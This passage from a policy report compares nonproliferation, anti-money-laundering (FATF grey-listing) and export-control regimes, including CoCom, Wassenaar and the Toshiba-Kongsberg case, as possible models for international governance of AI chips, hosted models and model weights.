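Many governments have been slow to legislate, even though the convention has inspectors. More than twenty years after it came into force, dozens of parties still had no law covering all the basic measures the OPCW looks for. Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. The other members eventually suspended some of its rights in the organisation, including its vote.

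The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while it was a party. Defectors revealed the programme. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States rejected a proposed verification system partly because it worried about proprietary information. AI developers would probably object to inspections of model weights or training data for the same reason.

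### Complaints about Resolution 1540

The resolution sets no penalty for states that implement it badly. The Council said only that it intended to monitor implementation closely and take further decisions if necessary. The eight states that had never reported simply got another letter in September 2025. The Council could impose sanctions in a serious case, but any permanent member could veto them, and Malaysia faced none for taking six years to act. Supporters can still argue that a binding duty gives other governments a legal basis for pressing a lax one.

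Members also disagree about what the committee is for. Security Council Report describes a Russian warning against the committee becoming "an invigilator, controller or judge". The United States complained that the experts had to seek approval for each action. In the 2022 negotiations on the mandate, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022), Russia put forward a rival draft and withdrew it only after Mexico moved a disputed passage on women's participation out of the binding part. The review was about as hard to negotiate as the mandate. Because the committee works by consensus, it is unlikely to publish a ranking of its members' enforcement.

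The resolution's text is itself a problem because it is vague. The words "appropriate effective" appear five times in paragraphs 2 and 3, and the Council defined neither word. Datan (2005) points out in *Security Council Resolution 1540* that the text also lacks a definition of "terrorist" for use in implementing it. The vagueness has advantages, because a small island without a chemical industry doesn't need the same export office as Germany, and a precise standard might never have won every vote. But it also lets a government call a weak law appropriate, and nobody has the job of challenging that claim.

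Poor countries may be willing to comply but lack the staff. The Council anticipated this and invited richer states to help. By November 2025, 46 states and 20 international organisations had offered assistance, but the committee had received only five new requests that year. This suggests that a lack of offers is not the main problem. A ministry may need trained people to work out what to ask for, or may have more urgent problems than controlling trade in centrifuge parts. The Point's *Gambia strengthens national security framework through UN Resolution 1540 implementations* (2026) reports that Gambia's defence ministry and the UN held a two-day workshop on the resolution for senior officials in July 2026. The agenda still included basic awareness and identifying what kinds of help the country needed.

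The most fundamental objection in 2004 was that the Council had no authority to legislate. The Charter lets it respond to threats to peace, which had usually meant a particular war or government, but this resolution had fifteen states writing general law for 191. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, raised this objection in the debate but voted for the resolution, which passed unanimously. Supporters answered that terrorists could exploit the gap in the law while governments spent years negotiating a treaty, and that in 2001 the Council had already ordered all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism. The resolution also leaves rights and obligations under the weapons treaties unchanged.

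The reply about urgency is fairly strong, but acting quickly meant imposing rules on governments that had not negotiated them. Those governments had less reason to feel committed to the rules, and the slow growth in action plans is consistent with that. Datan traces the text to what the five permanent members could agree on among themselves. They could agree fairly easily because none of them wanted terrorists to have these weapons and the resolution did not restrict their own arsenals. An order to control access to AI would affect the leading companies of at least two of the five.

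### Counting plutonium and copying files

These regimes rely heavily on physical scarcity. If someone steals 5 kg of plutonium, the closing stock falls by 5 kg and the accounts no longer balance. Copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place, so an inspector applying the plutonium formula would find zero material unaccounted for (MUF) no matter how many copies were taken. The table compares nuclear material with the main forms of access to AI.

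| | Nuclear material | AI chips | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an inspector count it? | By weight | By unit | At the provider | No |
| Does theft leave a gap in the stock? | Yes | Yes | No, if a thief copies the file | No |
| Does the user depend on the supplier? | For more material | Little after delivery | For every request | No |
| Can authorities take it back? | If they find it | If they find it | By closing the account | No |

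The thresholds depend on scarcity too. Inspectors can tolerate small discrepancies in plutonium because a few grams won't make a bomb, and chemical inspectors can skip plants below a certain output. A single copy of a model's weights can be copied without limit, so no amount is small enough to ignore. Recovery also depends on having a physical object to take back, such as the centrifuge parts that American aircraft took from Libya to Tennessee in January 2004.

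The nuclear regime has already had trouble with copyable files. Swiss investigators found electronic designs for nuclear warheads on computers belonging to the Tinners, a family of engineers who had worked for Khan. The Swiss government destroyed the files in 2007 but could not tell whether other copies existed. The IAEA reported in 2008 that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form, which made it easier to use and pass on. The damage was limited because a buyer with a perfect design still needed highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce. Chesterman recalls that Enrico Fermi, who built the first reactor, thought it was hopeless to try to stop basic nuclear knowledge from spreading.

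Chips are the closest thing AI has to such a bottleneck, and accounting, border checks and end-user controls could all work for them. But chips are much more common than centrifuges and have far more ordinary uses, so inspectors would have to track many more of them. Remote access also makes counting chips much less useful. It has no real nuclear counterpart, because a foreign customer who rented time on a centrifuge would still have to ship the enriched uranium home.

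The resolution's duties to secure and physically protect sensitive items would make sense for a model's weights until they are released, while they are on a few machines that the developer controls. Its duty to pass and enforce laws does not depend on countable material. A state can outlaw helping a terrorist group with a model just as it can outlaw selling the group a centrifuge. A software regime lacks the independent check that a nuclear audit provides, so outsiders would have to judge a government by its laws, its inspectors and its record of prosecutions. Governments already assess one another's controls on money laundering this way, and money also moves electronically.

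## Money-laundering rules: peer review backed by blacklists

Money laundering means disguising criminal money as honest income, and it usually requires a bank. A country whose banks ask few questions can earn fees from foreign criminals while the victims live elsewhere. In 1989 the G7, a group of large rich democracies, set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in Paris to deal with this. No treaty created the FATF, and it cannot fine a bank or overrule a government. Even so, FATF (2022) counted 206 jurisdictions committed to its standards, including both countries and territories such as Hong Kong that make their own financial laws.

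### From a recommendation to a bank account

The standards are 40 Recommendations on matters such as criminal law, bank supervision and company ownership. The FATF's member governments write them, and each government that accepts them must turn them into national law. Under such a law, when a trading company applies for an account, the bank must verify the company's identity and find its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. The bank must also learn what the account is for, monitor the payments and report suspicious ones to a government intelligence office. If it can't complete the checks, it must turn the company away.

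These are the original know-your-customer checks, and the proposed checks by data centres are named after them. Swiss banks agreed to identify their customers in 1977, after a scandal at a Credit Suisse branch, and the first version of the Recommendations spread the idea to other countries in 1990. American regulators proposed a rule called "Know Your Customer" in 1998 but withdrew it a few months later, after about 250,000 mostly hostile public comments. Congress did not require banks to verify customers' identities until after the attacks of September 2001.

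National supervisors inspect banks and punish failures. TD Bank, a Canadian bank with a large American business, processed more than $400 million for a laundering network without reporting the transactions in time. It paid about $3.1 billion in American penalties, according to ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026).

Fines of this size also make banks careful about foreign banks. A bank in Côte d'Ivoire usually can't make dollar payments by itself, so it keeps an account with a larger correspondent bank, often in New York, which makes the payments for it. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime office, tells American banks to run risk-based checks on such accounts. They have to consider how well the foreign bank's home country supervises banks, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). A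 New York bank can't easily judge Ivorian supervision for itself, but it can consult the FATF's evaluations.

### How evaluators score a country

In a mutual evaluation, officials from other governments examine a country's laws and enforcement. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes the steps. The FATF's secretariat assembles a team of about five experts offered by other governments, including specialists in law, finance and policing. The country sends them documents and must show that its system works. The team then visits for about ten working days. At least 27 weeks later, the FATF's members debate the draft report at a plenary meeting and decide its final content.

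Large economies take longer to review. The team that visited Canada in November 2025 stayed three weeks and interviewed about 700 people from government and business, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada's AML Report Card* (2026). The team's report is 400 pages long.

The evaluators rate the country's laws against each of the 40 Recommendations as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. They also rate results on eleven outcomes as high, substantial, moderate or low. The outcomes include whether supervisors correct weak banks, whether police can find out who owns a company, and whether the state confiscates criminal money. The FATF started scoring outcomes in the round of evaluations that began in 2013, because a country can pass good laws without using them.

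FATF found this gap almost everywhere when it added up the marks of the first 120 countries.

| What the evaluators examined | Countries that did well |
|---|---|
| Laws that carry out the 40 Recommendations | 76% |
| Laws on identifying who owns a company | 52% |
| Supervision in practice | 10% |
| Identifying who owns a company in practice | 9% |
| Prevention by banks and other businesses in practice | 3% |

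The 76% was up from 36% in 2012. The gap between laws and results is probably a little smaller than it looks, since the FATF updated the marks for laws when countries improved them but took the marks for results from the original evaluations. A country that was evaluated in 2015 and reformed by 2020 got credit only for its new laws. The last row also includes lawyers, estate agents and small firms, which did worse than the large international banks.

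The current round, which will last nearly six years, gives more weight to results. Each country gets a roadmap of the most important actions to complete within three years, according to FATF (2025). By the end of October 2026 the FATF had adopted reports on nine members, including Malaysia, Singapore and the United States. Canada received twelve actions. The evaluators thought Canada was better at understanding risks and collecting financial intelligence than at prosecuting launderers or recovering their money.

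### Côte d'Ivoire's two years on the grey list

A poor evaluation can put a country on one of two public lists. The grey list names countries with serious weaknesses that have agreed to fix them by a deadline. The black list names countries that have done too little, which in late 2026 were Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF asks all governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, which can mean ending banking relationships. It asks for closer checks on Myanmar and has threatened countermeasures if the country makes no further progress by February 2027.

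The West African regional body GIABA, one of nine that apply the FATF's method to their own members, adopted its evaluation of Côte d'Ivoire in 2023. Countries with poor results normally get a year to improve before the FATF considers listing them. The FATF put Côte d'Ivoire on the grey list on 25 October 2024, and the government agreed to an action plan for better supervision, investigations and information sharing. According to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026), the country supervised its banks more closely, gave authorities better access to company ownership records and brought more prosecutions.

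In June 2026 the FATF judged the plan substantially complete and sent a team to check that the reforms were real and would last. It removed Côte d'Ivoire from the list on 30 October, two years and five days after listing it. Bulgaria, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco left the list the same day. Monaco, one of the richest places in the world, had been on it slightly longer, since June 2024.

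Vietnam has been on the FATF's grey list since 2023. Giles Thomson, the FATF's president, expressed significant concern about its progress and told it to carry out its overdue plan, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Vietnam may have moved slowly partly because foreign manufacturers want to be there regardless of the list.

### What a listing costs

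Banks react to grey-listing even though the FATF explicitly says it doesn't oblige them to do anything extra for every customer linked to the country. Many use automated systems that rate countries by risk, and they update the ratings when the FATF publishes its lists. A lower rating can mean more questions about each payment, tighter limits or the end of a correspondent account.

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), by the International Monetary Fund economists Kida and Paetzold, gives the best-known estimate of the damage from gray-listing. It covers 81 mostly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, 28 of which the FATF had listed. Listed countries often have other problems that put investors off, so Kida and Paetzold collected 2,842 possible control variables, built from credit ratings, exchange rates, American interest rates and similar data. To choose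 among them, they used lasso, a form of regression that penalises complexity and so drops variables that predict little. They ran it once to find what predicts capital inflows and once to find what predicts a listing, and kept every variable that either run selected. They then estimated the effect of the listing itself with an ordinary regression that included those variables as controls.

Capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of quarterly GDP between three quarters before the listing and three quarters after it, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.6% to 10.5%. A country that produces $40 billion a year, or $10 billion a quarter, would receive about $760 million less foreign capital per quarter.

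That is a very large effect for a public statement, since only about a quarter of emerging economies had a bigger quarterly fall during the global financial crisis. The estimate rests on few cases, because listings made up 0.7% of the observations. When Kida and Paetzold narrowed the window to one quarter on each side, the fall shrank to 4.8%. The window opens before the listing, so the estimate may include investors' reactions to the bad news that led to the listing.

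Lagarda and Verastegui, of the Inter-American Development Bank, used related methods on a larger sample of 86 countries, 45 of them listed. They found that inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $130 million to $260 million a quarter in the same imaginary country. They also compared flows just before and just after the publication date, which is a better test of the list's effect, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. After a country left the list, inflows recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss, perhaps because a bank that has closed a correspondent account has to pay to set it up again.

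The results of older studies differ. Kida and Paetzold cite studies by Kudrle on 38 tax havens and by Balakina and colleagues on 126 countries that found no consistent effect of listing on overall bank flows. But Collin and colleagues used monthly records from SWIFT, the network that carries banks' payment messages, and found that other countries sent 7% to 10% fewer payments to a country after its listing. Most of the studies that found little effect used annual data, which can hide a sudden drop followed by a recovery.

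The 2026 estimate is more reliable because it draws on more listings and separates the publication date from what came before. Even the smaller loss is large enough to matter to a finance minister. But the studies measure only money in formal channels, and some of the lost money may have moved to informal transfer networks or cryptocurrency, where it is harder to trace. The studies also don't measure whether criminals laundered less.

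### Paper compliance and lost bank accounts

The FATF complains that many countries take a "tick box" approach, passing laws without caring about results. Lagarda and Verastegui cite a stronger criticism from Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance at an economic cost. The FATF can answer that it now scores results and visits a country before removing it from the list, so Côte d'Ivoire could not have left by passing laws alone.

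However, most of those results are counts of official activity, such as inspections and convictions, and nobody knows how much laundering that activity prevents. American authorities won 6,441 individual convictions for money laundering between 2021 and 2025 and recovered more than $18 billion in criminal assets, according to ABC Color, but these figures don't show whether laundering fell. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026) puts the worldwide cost of compliance at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and reports that confiscations are small and nobody measures the preventive effect.

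The rules also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. A bank has a commercial reason to keep a customer only if

r > k + p × F.

Here r is the yearly profit from the account before any extra checks, k is the cost of those checks, p is the yearly chance that the account leads to a fine, and F is the size of the fine. Suppose an honest money-transfer firm earns a bank $100,000 a year in profit before extra checks, and the checks cost $40,000. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a $1 billion fine, the expected fine is another $100,000, so the bank closes the account, a practice called de-risking. In 2013 Barclays tried to close the account of Dahabshiil, a firm that many Somalis abroad used to send money to their families, but a London court temporarily stopped it. The bank's calculation doesn't include the families' losses.

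The FATF answers that it asks for checks in proportion to the risk and has never told banks to drop whole countries. It also asks governments to protect remittances and humanitarian aid, as in its statements on Myanmar. This describes the rules fairly but does little to change the incentive, because banks are rarely fined for refusing an honest customer. Grey-listing may also affect public money. Lagarda and Verastegui report that De Koker and colleagues found that listed countries received less development aid and lending from international institutions.

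### Who writes the rules and who gets listed

The FATF has 38 member countries and territories, including Russia, which it suspended in 2023. Other jurisdictions take part mainly through the regional bodies and have much less say in what the Recommendations require. The FATF's first blacklist, in June 2000, named 15 countries and territories, none of which was a member. In early 2025, more than half of the grey list was in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the Basel Institute on Governance (2025).

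In October 2024 the FATF changed its criteria. Among countries with poor evaluations, it now gives priority to its own members, high-income countries and those with financial sectors above $10 billion. It will normally not give priority to the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk, and it may then give them two years to improve before a decision. FATF (2024) expected the change to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the next round. Only 7 of the 22 countries and territories on the list in February 2026 were in sub-Saharan Africa, but the new criteria can't explain much of this low share, because they apply to evaluations in the current round. Several African countries had left the list because they finished their plans.

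The FATF has also invited Kenya, Jamaica and Nigeria into its meetings as guests. In October 2026 it agreed to tailor evaluations to countries with little capacity, after finding that 84% of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries were rated low. Two FATF members, Türkiye and South Africa, have themselves spent time on the grey list.

The United States is a harder test. FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) identified serious gaps in access to information about who owns American companies. Congress responded with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which required many companies to report their owners to the Treasury. FATF then raised the American rating on the relevant Recommendation from non-compliant to largely compliant, according to its *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering*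 (2024). In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from the reporting requirement. It made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and announced that it would delete what Americans had already reported, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Final Rule Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for US Companies* (2026).

The FATF published its new evaluation of the United States on 1 December 2026. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) reports that it rated ownership transparency low. The United States has three years to carry out its roadmap and must report back more closely than countries with better marks. It stayed off the grey list because it did well on nine of the eleven outcomes and met 30 of the 40 Recommendations. Peer review seems to have helped bring about a US ownership law, but could not keep it in force.

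Grey-listing would probably do little to the United States. It hurts a country by making foreign banks wary of it, but the most important of those banks are American or depend on access to dollars, and they can't easily become wary of the country that issues them.

### Would the same pressure work for AI?

Market pressure on Côte d'Ivoire works because its banks need dollars and relatively few large banks supply them. The large banks face heavy fines if they handle dirty money, so they pay attention when the FATF publishes a warning. Advanced AI chips also come from few suppliers, and American law can punish sellers who let the chips reach forbidden buyers. A public list of countries where diverted chips tend to disappear would help sellers, who can't inspect every warehouse. Malaysia wants data centres and needs imported chips to fill them, so it would have good reason to stay off the list.

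The pressure would act more slowly on a country that rents out computing power from chips it already has. The country would lose new deliveries and perhaps investors, but it would go on earning money from its existing machines for years. To work faster, a listing would have to threaten something else, such as the operators' access to banks or foreign customers.

For hosted models, nobody plays the role of correspondent banks. A business that uses a model from a badly supervised developer doesn't risk a $3 billion fine, so it has little reason to care how the developer's home state performed in a review. Governments could change this by making business customers liable, though that would put a large new burden on millions of firms. With open weights, companies have nothing to withdraw after the release.

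Evaluators would also need agreed standards and evidence. The FATF judges a country against 40 standards, using bank records, reports of suspicious transactions and court cases. Governments have no agreed standard for AI access, and much of the evidence stays inside companies. Foreign experts visiting Washington in July 2026 could have interviewed 700 people without learning of the Medicare break-in, which Australia did not hear about until September. Governments would have to make companies report incidents before evaluators could usefully score results.

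A blacklist could hurt the United States and China least, and they are the countries that matter most. In banking, even a government with very lax rules can need access to New York's banks. In AI, other countries depend on the United States and China far more than the reverse. Either could probably also keep itself off a list, because the FATF decides by consensus and an AI body that included both would likely do the same. Proposals to certify countries for access to AI copy parts of the FATF system, and they would have the most force with countries like Malaysia, which import chips and want more of them.

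A strict AI list could also repeat the FATF's mistake with money-transfer firms. A chip seller or cloud company that faces enormous penalties for serving one bad customer, and none for refusing a good one, would tend to drop small customers in listed countries first. A university in a poor country might lose access to computing power because its government has too few inspectors, while a well-funded smuggler would set up a company in an unlisted country.

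## Export controls: national laws loosely coordinated

An export control is a national law that makes companies get permission before they send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments coordinate these laws through several international groups. None of these groups grades its members' enforcement as the FATF does, or publishes a list of lax countries. The United States has sometimes made up for this by pressing other governments to punish their own companies, or by applying American rules to foreign companies directly.

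### How a state controls an export

An exporter first checks the control list, which describes items by what they can do. The EU's list has ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace. According to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), new entries for data-centre chips took effect on 20 November 2026. They cover chips with a total processing performance, a measure of peak computing power, of at least 1,600 but below 6,000, and a performance density of at least 5.92. Density is total processing performance divided by the relevant chip area in square millimetres. Stronger chips were already on the list. A chip that scores 2,400 on 400 mm² has a density of 6 and needs a licence, but with an area of 500 mm² its density would be 4.8 and it would not need one. Exact thresholds are easy to apply, but a designer can aim just below them.

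National authorities issue the licences, even in the EU. Many listed goods can go to trusted countries such as Japan under a standing permission. For other destinations, officials look at the buyer and the intended use. The buyer usually signs an end-use statement, naming the final user and promising not to pass the item to a forbidden one. Officials can ask the buyer's government to confirm delivery, or ask to visit the site later. They can't visit every buyer, so the system depends heavily on honest paperwork.

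Lists of controlled goods are often out of date, as Britain found with the inverters that Pakistan bought in 1978. Many countries therefore have a catch-all clause, which requires a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knows, or officials have told it, that the buyer wants them for a weapons programme. Under American rules, an exporter that is aware of a high probability of such use counts as knowing, and a seller who deliberately avoids asking questions can still be guilty.

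Controls also apply to knowledge that crosses a border without a shipment, for example when an engineer emails a design. American rules also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. A Californian chip company may need a licence before a Chinese engineer on its staff can open certain files, unless the engineer is a permanent resident. The EU has no general equivalent. The June 2026 order to Anthropic, which covered its foreign employees, also treated access inside the United States as access abroad. But American rules generally exclude technology and software that someone has already published. This protects academic research, but it also means that ordinary export controls largely don't apply to a model whose weights anyone can download.

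Blacklists apply to buyers instead of goods. Under the best known, the US Commerce Department's Entity List, sellers need a licence to supply a listed company with items subject to US export controls, and officials often refuse. Listed companies could long avoid this by buying through unlisted subsidiaries. In September 2025 the department extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies together own at least half. The rule applies, for example, if one listed company owns 30% and another owns 20%. According to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026), it would not automatically apply to a company that a listed firm controls through the board without owning half of it.

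The department issued the ownership rule to close a loophole in US security controls, then suspended it six weeks later. According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), the suspension was part of a trade truce in which China, in return, suspended its restrictions on exports of rare earth minerals. The truce now runs until 10 January 2027.

The department can also write to a single company to say that sales of a certain product or to a certain customer present an unacceptable risk and now require a licence. Nvidia received such a letter in August 2022 about its most powerful chips. A letter can take effect at once, with no public consultation. But it binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor can go on selling until it gets its own letter or the department writes a general rule.

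### A committee in Paris

In January 1950 the United States and its European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet Union and its allies. It had no treaty and never more than 17 members. The members agreed by consensus on lists of goods to control, and each then wrote the lists into its own law and enforced them on its own companies. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey 2023) explains that CoCom kept its lists secret, and hid its own existence until 1953, because some European governments could not have defended a public arrangement at home.

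A member that wanted to sell a highly sensitive item to a communist country needed the consent of all the others. The United States asked for the most exceptions and also vetoed the most requests, and its partners noticed this. The arrangement was still useful to them because each government could see what the others had agreed to withhold, and so had less reason to fear that another member was quietly selling what it had refused to sell. In Varian's weakest-link model, each participant's effort depends on this kind of assurance.

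The assurance was imperfect. In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. Washington refused, then changed its mind because French companies were offering similar presses. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel 1989) reports that investigators found France had exported its presses to the Soviet Union without asking CoCom. CoCom nevertheless turned down Cyril Bath's sale, on the ground that France had never admitted to its own.

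CoCom could not punish a member for this. In the 1980s it had about a dozen permanent staff and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year. Members also depended on Eastern bloc trade to different degrees, since it made up 1.7% of American exports but 2 to 6% of the trade of the larger European countries. So b, the profit lost to foreign rivals in the earlier condition for when a state enforces, was usually larger for the Europeans.

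### Propeller machines for the Soviet navy

CoCom rules barred sales to the Soviet Union of machine tools with three or more independent axes of movement. Cutting smoother, quieter submarine propellers requires a machine that can move in many directions at once. An American spy ring had told Moscow how well the US Navy could hear Soviet submarines by the noise of their propellers.

In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, in which the electronics group Toshiba Corporation owned just over half the shares. The parties signed contracts in 1981 for four nine-axis milling machines, each two storeys high. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) puts the price at $17.4 million. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computers that guided the machines.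 C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses, handled the export.

Both manufacturers lied on their licence applications. Toshiba Machine declared a simpler model with two axes, for an electricity utility in Leningrad. Kongsberg also said that its computers were for simple machines. No Japanese official noticed that the machines leaving the country were not the ones on the permit. Japanese and Norwegian engineers then travelled to the Soviet Union six times to install them in a Leningrad shipyard. Toshiba Machine later sold four five-axis machines, disguised as drilling equipment, for another $10.7 million.

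The licensing offices were poorly placed to catch this. Norway had six officials for its whole export-licensing system, and Japan had 34 inspectors. The US National Academies describe the Japanese system before 1987 as based largely on trust between ministry and industry. Japanese newspapers reported a memo in which a ministry employee explained to Toshiba how to get around CoCom's rules.

Accounts of the discovery differ. Japanese officials said that Wako Koeki's Moscow manager demanded money for his silence, did not get it, and wrote to CoCom in December 1985. Pentagon officials said they had put the story together from several clues. A Detroit newspaper made the case public on 27 April 1987. Norway had admitted the violations by then, and Japan did so by July, after "several months of foot-dragging", according to the CIA's *The Toshiba Case*.

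Nobody knew how much damage the sales had done. One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that catching up would cost the United States $25 to $30 billion. Other estimates ran from $1 billion to $100 billion. The Soviet navy had also made advances of its own, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from the machines. The US Navy bore most of the cost. Japan and Norway also had reason to fear Soviet submarines, but they had been relying on the Americans to find them.

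Congress then gave the Japanese and Norwegian governments a stronger reason to act. Members smashed Toshiba radios outside the Capitol, and the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban most Toshiba imports. The Christian Science Monitor reported that sanctions could cost the company up to $4 billion a year in sales, more than 140 times what Toshiba Machine had earned from the two deals. According to Tech Monitor, the Reagan administration suspended the blanket permission for shipping American goods to Toshiba and Kongsberg, so officials had to approve sensitive shipments one by one.

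Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to the Soviet bloc for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million, and stopped C. Itoh's machine-tool exports there for three months. Japan also raised the maximum prison sentence for such violations from three years to five and the maximum export ban from one year to three, and promised to increase its inspectors to 80. Toshiba Corporation's chairman and president resigned, although nobody had shown that the parent company knew of the sales. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading arm and charged its manager with giving false information. It also proposed a law extending the time limit for prosecuting export offences from two years to ten. The two-year limit was a serious weakness because the case had come to light about four years after the first deliveries.

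The White House opposed the sanctions bills. According to the Reagan Library (1987), the administration believed the real problem was weak national control systems, which allied governments were responsible for fixing. Officials also worried that other countries would copy the sanctions and use them against American companies. IBM, Motorola and other large firms lobbied against a ban because they bought parts from Toshiba. The law Congress passed in August 1988 was much milder than the Senate's version. It barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years, and the parent companies lost only their federal contracts for the same period.

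Wrubel thought even a limited American penalty needed justification, because the machines contained no American technology and the companies had broken Japanese and Norwegian law. She proposed that the home state punish first and the United States step in only if that punishment was weaker than an American company would have received. By that test, Japan's administrative penalties did fairly well, but its court penalties did badly. In 1988 a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $16,000, and gave two employees suspended sentences.

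The pressure was also selective. Norwegian investigators found that several other Western companies, possibly including American ones, had been selling the Soviet Union forbidden equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Toshiba's lawyers complained that Congress had not singled out British, French or German companies. Still, Japan changed its law within months, which is good evidence that outside pressure can make a state enforce rules against its own firms. But Japan had accepted the export rules decades earlier, so Washington only had to persuade it to check whether companies were obeying them.

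### Wassenaar and the Russian veto

After the Soviet Union collapsed, CoCom's members saw little reason to keep an embargo against countries they wanted to trade with, and they dissolved CoCom in March 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its members agree on common lists of goods to control and exchange information about their exports, but each decides alone whether to grant a licence.

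| | CoCom | Wassenaar |
|---|---|---|
| Members | At most 17, all aligned with the United States | 42, including Russia |
| Target | The Soviet Union and other communist states | No named country |
| Can a member veto another's sale? | Yes, for the most sensitive goods | No |
| Can a member make a sale that another has refused? | No | Yes |

SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, describes the Wassenaar commitments as politically but not legally binding. Wasil and colleagues add that Wassenaar has no power to inspect or enforce, and no formal way to expel a member. Changing this would need Russia's agreement.

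The need for consensus was a modest handicap until Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Since then Russia has blocked controls on new technologies, according to reports that the European Commission cited in 2024. The international clubs have still agreed on many changes, which the EU included in its 2026 list, but several of them loosened controls, for example on industrial lasers and batteries. The Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological items and doesn't include Russia, tightened its control on machines that make DNA to cover those that can build chains longer than 500 units, down from 1,500. Russia's absence may not fully explain why that group could agree, because different technologies raise different disputes.

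Governments have responded by agreeing on controls in smaller groups. EU members accepted extra commitments in May 2025 and April 2026, which allowed the Commission to list quantum computers, data-centre chips and chip-making equipment without Wassenaar's approval. Several countries had already acted alone. Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list* names the Netherlands, France, Spain, Italy and the United Kingdom, and warns of a patchwork within the EU's single market. As one remedy, an EU member may require licences for items on another member's national list, and the Commission published a compilation of these lists in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

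In September 2024 the United States tried to reward countries that match its controls on certain advanced technologies by introducing a licence exemption for them. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* describes this as part of an early step toward a new regime. Smaller groups can act faster because fewer members have to agree, but a group without China leaves out an increasingly important supplier.

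### American rules for foreign-made goods

American law controls some foreign-made products because they contain American parts. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product generally needs an American licence if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% if it is going to one of a few embargoed countries. A $100,000 machine with $20,000 of such parts could go to India without a licence, but not to Iran. For some advanced items, any amount of controlled American content is enough to require a licence.

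The foreign direct product rule covers certain goods made abroad using American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment comes from American technology, even if the goods contain no American parts. After the Commerce Department put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, Huawei kept ordering chips from foreign factories that used American tools. In 2020 the department extended the rule to those chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made Huawei's best chips, stopped taking Huawei's orders because it could not easily replace its American equipment.

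In February 2022 the United States used the same rule to build a coalition against Russia. It applied the rule to a wide range of goods bound for Russia and Belarus, but exempted countries that committed to substantially similar controls. Casey counts 37 countries that did so. A government could therefore keep its companies under its own law by enforcing the common standard, or let American officials enforce the rule on them. Most of the 37 opposed the invasion and might well have acted anyway, so the exemption's effect is uncertain.

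Kevin Wolf, a former US export control official quoted by Casey, said that some allies share Washington's aims but lack the legal power or political will to impose controls themselves, and are glad that American rules apply instead. Such a country avoids a domestic quarrel and perhaps Chinese retaliation, but it gains no experience of enforcing controls.

### Objections and legal countermeasures

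Governments that object to another country's export controls have usually ordered their companies to disobey them. In the 1982 pipeline dispute, France and Britain directed companies to honour their Soviet contracts despite the American ban, and a Dutch court ordered the subsidiary of an American firm to deliver. The United States cut some of these companies off from American goods, but President Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982, five months after extending them to companies abroad.

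The EU turned this response into a permanent law in 1996, after Congress threatened foreign companies that did business in Cuba, Iran and Libya. The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies from complying with the American laws on its list, denies recognition to foreign judgments based on those laws, and lets companies sue to recover their losses. The EU also complained to the World Trade Organization, and the Clinton administration agreed to keep waiving the main penalties against Europeans.

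The statute did much less in 2018, when the United States reimposed its sanctions on Iran. The EU added the revived sanctions to the statute's list, but Total, Siemens and other large companies left Iran anyway. They risked a fine in Europe if they openly obeyed Washington, and the loss of the American market and dollar payments if they did not. The statute was also written for sanctions on Cuba and Iran, not for controls on chips. A newer law, the Anti-Coercion Instrument of 2023, allows the EU to respond to economic pressure with tariffs or limits on access to its market. It puts pressure on the foreign government instead of on a European company caught between two laws, but the EU can use it only if enough member states agree.

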